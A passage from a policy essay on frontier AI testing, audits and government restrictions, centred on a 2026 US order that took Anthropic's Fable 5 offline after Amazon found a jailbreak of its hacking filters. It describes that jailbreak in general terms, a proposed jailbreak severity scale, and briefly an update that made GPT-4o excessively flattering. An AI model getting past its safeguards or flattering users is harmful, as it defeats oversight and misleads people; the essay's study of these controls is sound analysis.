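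The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models much more capable than their predecessors, and white-box access for the largest advances or when the decision to release a model depends on the test result. The last condition seems the most important for lawmakers, since it applies to every law that lets a test keep a model off the market.

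Developers have some reason to resist giving outside testers access, because testers could leak trade secrets or cause harm with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controlled connections, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers.

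Even a well-equipped auditor can't yet be sure that a company is telling the truth. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither this level nor the third is feasible yet. The outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would therefore probably have to make decisions with less assurance than they should have.

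Auditors also have a conflict of interest if they depend on fees from the developers they assess. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, an audit of the first Claude Mythos Preview would have provided little information about the stronger version that later had the same name.

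Governments don't need fees from developers, and their intelligence agencies may know more about real attackers. On 5 May 2026, CAISI, the US testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. This deals with one common cause of false reassurance, which is that safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the centre since 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. The testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result could presumably refuse.

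Government testers can also come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US centre, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China might prefer not to hear that a new model is dangerous, or might be harsher on a company it dislikes.

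The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about the arrangement, even though it had an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

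Capability tests need some secrecy, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. But if the whole method is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the testers gave the model enough attempts, good tools or realistic targets. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the tests, since they already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. However, these centres depend on government contracts, so they could more easily resist pressure from a developer than from the agencies whose work they were checking.

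## When a capability has led to a restriction

Developers have held back models because of their abilities since at least 2019, when the ability at issue was writing deceptive text. The US government first restricted models for this reason in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order over hacking ability led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

### GPT-2 and deceptive text

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. Its evidence was mostly samples of the model's writing and its own reasoning about misuse, and no regulator was involved.

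OpenAI then released the model in stages, from smallest to largest, using the number of parameters as a proxy for danger. The first version had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reports that when researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last doubling in size therefore added very little credibility, which made it hard to justify continuing to withhold the full model.

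The restriction lasted about nine months, and OpenAI said at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may never have been great, or the misuse may have been hard to detect. The delay can't have achieved much after August, when two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing.

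### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much better evidence when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found flaws in code that human experts had studied for decades, and it could combine several flaws into a working attack. AISI also tested the model, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

Anthropic gave the model only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers got similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft. About 40 more American software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

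When a release is limited, somebody has to decide who gets the model, and foreign governments and companies soon wanted it too. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The longer list still damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

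### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of that next model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters meant to block its hacking skills. Both used the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release.

Amazon's researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way past some of those safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior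 officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and provided no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

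Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models, whether abroad or in the United States. He had not told Anthropic to shut them down, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Nationality is an odd basis for restricting access to a dangerous capability. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British bank's security team could not. The rule makes more sense if the main worry was foreign spies, though they could presumably have used an American's account.

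### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions can be roughly right, because Lutnick cited a legal category of risk without explaining which of the models' capabilities created that risk.

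Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to one official, the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. An official also said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". Any model at that level would have to go through the administration first. This is a capability threshold, but it refers to one company's product, and outsiders would need to know which tests the government had used to tell whether another model had reached it.

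David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the strongest version of the government's case, claiming that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

### Anthropic's objections

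Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, argues that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company, outside testers and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a *universal* jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills.

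Anthropic also objected to the order's implied standard that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall. It doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak, so it argued that this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

Anthropic published a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. By then it had tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify them. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact it had not mentioned on 12 June. All eight other models it tested on that flaw, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

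If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra help. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, but at least one outsider agreed. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and she thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

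The government has a better argument if the concern was what the underlying model could do. A harmless answer that gets past a filter still shows that the filter can fail, and a more skilled attacker might find a failure that matters. Officials who wanted a few weeks to repair their own systems could reasonably have preferred not to take that risk. But Anthropic had said at the launch, before Amazon's tests, that Fable's filters were imperfect. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also tested Fable before the release and approved it. Officials would therefore have had much the same reason to object on 8 June.

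Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Officials also complained to reporters about Anthropic's attitude, including a "lack of seriousness" about the release, which might be a fair criticism but isn't evidence about the model's abilities.

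### A threshold that nobody published

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what standard he had used. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the people who prepared them. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight models still in public use, had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

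A developer would need those answers to know whether its next model was at risk. A published threshold might, for example, have required a licence for any model that can write working exploits for more than a given share of a set of real flaws. Anthropic could then have tested Fable before the launch, with and without the safeguards, and another laboratory could have checked the result.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have been impressed by the safeguards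 and still thought the remaining risk too high, but nobody outside the government can tell without seeing its evaluation.

The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Kessler said that other departments don't necessarily review such letters as they do licence applications.

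Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot counts as such a release, because the user receives answers but never the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask enough questions to train a copy through distillation. However, the regulations already exempt finished software from the rule on foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

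Rozenshtein suggests a different argument for the government, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a tool for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block such answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they could.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to block a model, and days before the order Dario Amodei had called for that power in an essay, provided that third parties assessed the risk and the law protected companies from political favouritism. Anthropic objected that this order did not come from a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

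### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The list had about 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos model, was among those the order affected. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer hacking safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it.

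Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

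Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to a weaker model. Someone who kept trying would probably get through eventually, but Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

The filters were already designed to block many harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past them therefore gets answers only to requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June fell within this margin. On this view, a regulator should ask how far past the filter a jailbreak gets, as well as whether one exists.

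To measure that, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It didn't publish a score for Amazon's technique, but its description suggests roughly these results:

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique, judging by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes the user far beyond existing tools | Very low, since weaker models could do the same |
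| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Low, since it unlocked one kind of behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Unclear, since the request was simple but the flaws were minor |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily find or learn it | Probably high, since it resembles a normal request to check code |

A jailbreak that is useless to attackers could still get high marks on the last two scores, so how the scores combine matters a lot. The other scores should probably count only if there is some capability gain, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't do much harm, however easy it is. The June proposal included neither a formula nor a score at which a government should act.

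The order affected other developers too. OpenAI initially limited three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after talks with officials, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't think the process was quite optimal. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

### Voluntary reviews and outside auditors

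Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified hacking tests and voluntary federal reviews. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop the tests and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Fifty of those days remained when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

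Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) points out that nothing in the framework authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Yet Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials justified their treatment of Anthropic partly by saying it had failed to "honor" the order. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the order's pathway. A company may still refuse a review, but it has good reason to think it could then lose the right to sell the model abroad.

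According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the executive order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecuting misuse doesn't require judging which models are too capable.

Since September, the administration has paid more attention to how companies manage their models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force told companies to report incidents.

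In early December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

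These commitments don't restrict any model yet. None of them names an ability or a level at which a company must hold a model back, and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor could still help by checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. For a case like Fable, the auditor would also need the right to test the model and its safeguards before release, and somebody to report to if the results were bad.

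### The dispute over cryptography

A disagreement in December 2026 was about research findings more than access to a model. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates, and AI systems have recently become good enough at mathematics to find new weaknesses in it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

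The companies replied on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was for Fable. A software company can often repair an ordinary flaw with one update, but replacing a widely used encryption method means changing a huge number of products, some of which nobody maintains. Publishing an attack early could leave all of them exposed for years. However, secrecy also prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are or helping to design replacements.

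A pause is harder to defend because it would bind only two companies. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strong if rivals are close behind. If they are a year behind, a pause might give defenders useful time, but only if the defenders already know enough to start replacing the weak methods. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into those of other countries. A weakness known only to the agency and two companies is useful for breaking in, so officials outside the NSA should probably have a say in how long it stays secret.

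### European enforcement

The EU's AI Office has had stronger formal powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. The European Commission, which includes the Office, can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

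The Office started with the mildest of these powers, sending developers formal requests for information three weeks after the start date. These requests give officials a written record before they decide whether to go further, which is close to what the four House members wanted from Lutnick. The requests don't limit what a model can do or who can use it.

### Manipulation and planning

No government or developer appears to have restricted a general-purpose model for its planning ability alone. Planning contributed to the danger in the hacking cases, since an attacker has to combine many steps, but neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department cited it as a separate reason.

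OpenAI has voluntarily restricted GPT-2 and Voice Engine over concerns about deception, but neither decision followed a test showing that the system could change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. GPT-2 is the clearest example, because OpenAI worried mainly that people would use its text to deceive others, although phishing, one form of such deception, is also a way to break into computers. In March 2024, OpenAI limited Voice Engine, a more specialised system, to a few partners because it could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording.

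In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model excessively flattering. Flattery can be manipulative, but the problem was the model's tendency to flatter rather than its ability to manipulate. OpenAI fixed this by going back to an earlier version that was about as capable. That remedy wouldn't work for an ability the developer can't remove.

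The closest government action came in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The authority acted under privacy law and objected partly to the lack of age checks. It did not have to measure how persuasive the chatbot was, and a much less capable one with the same users and no age checks could have faced the same order.
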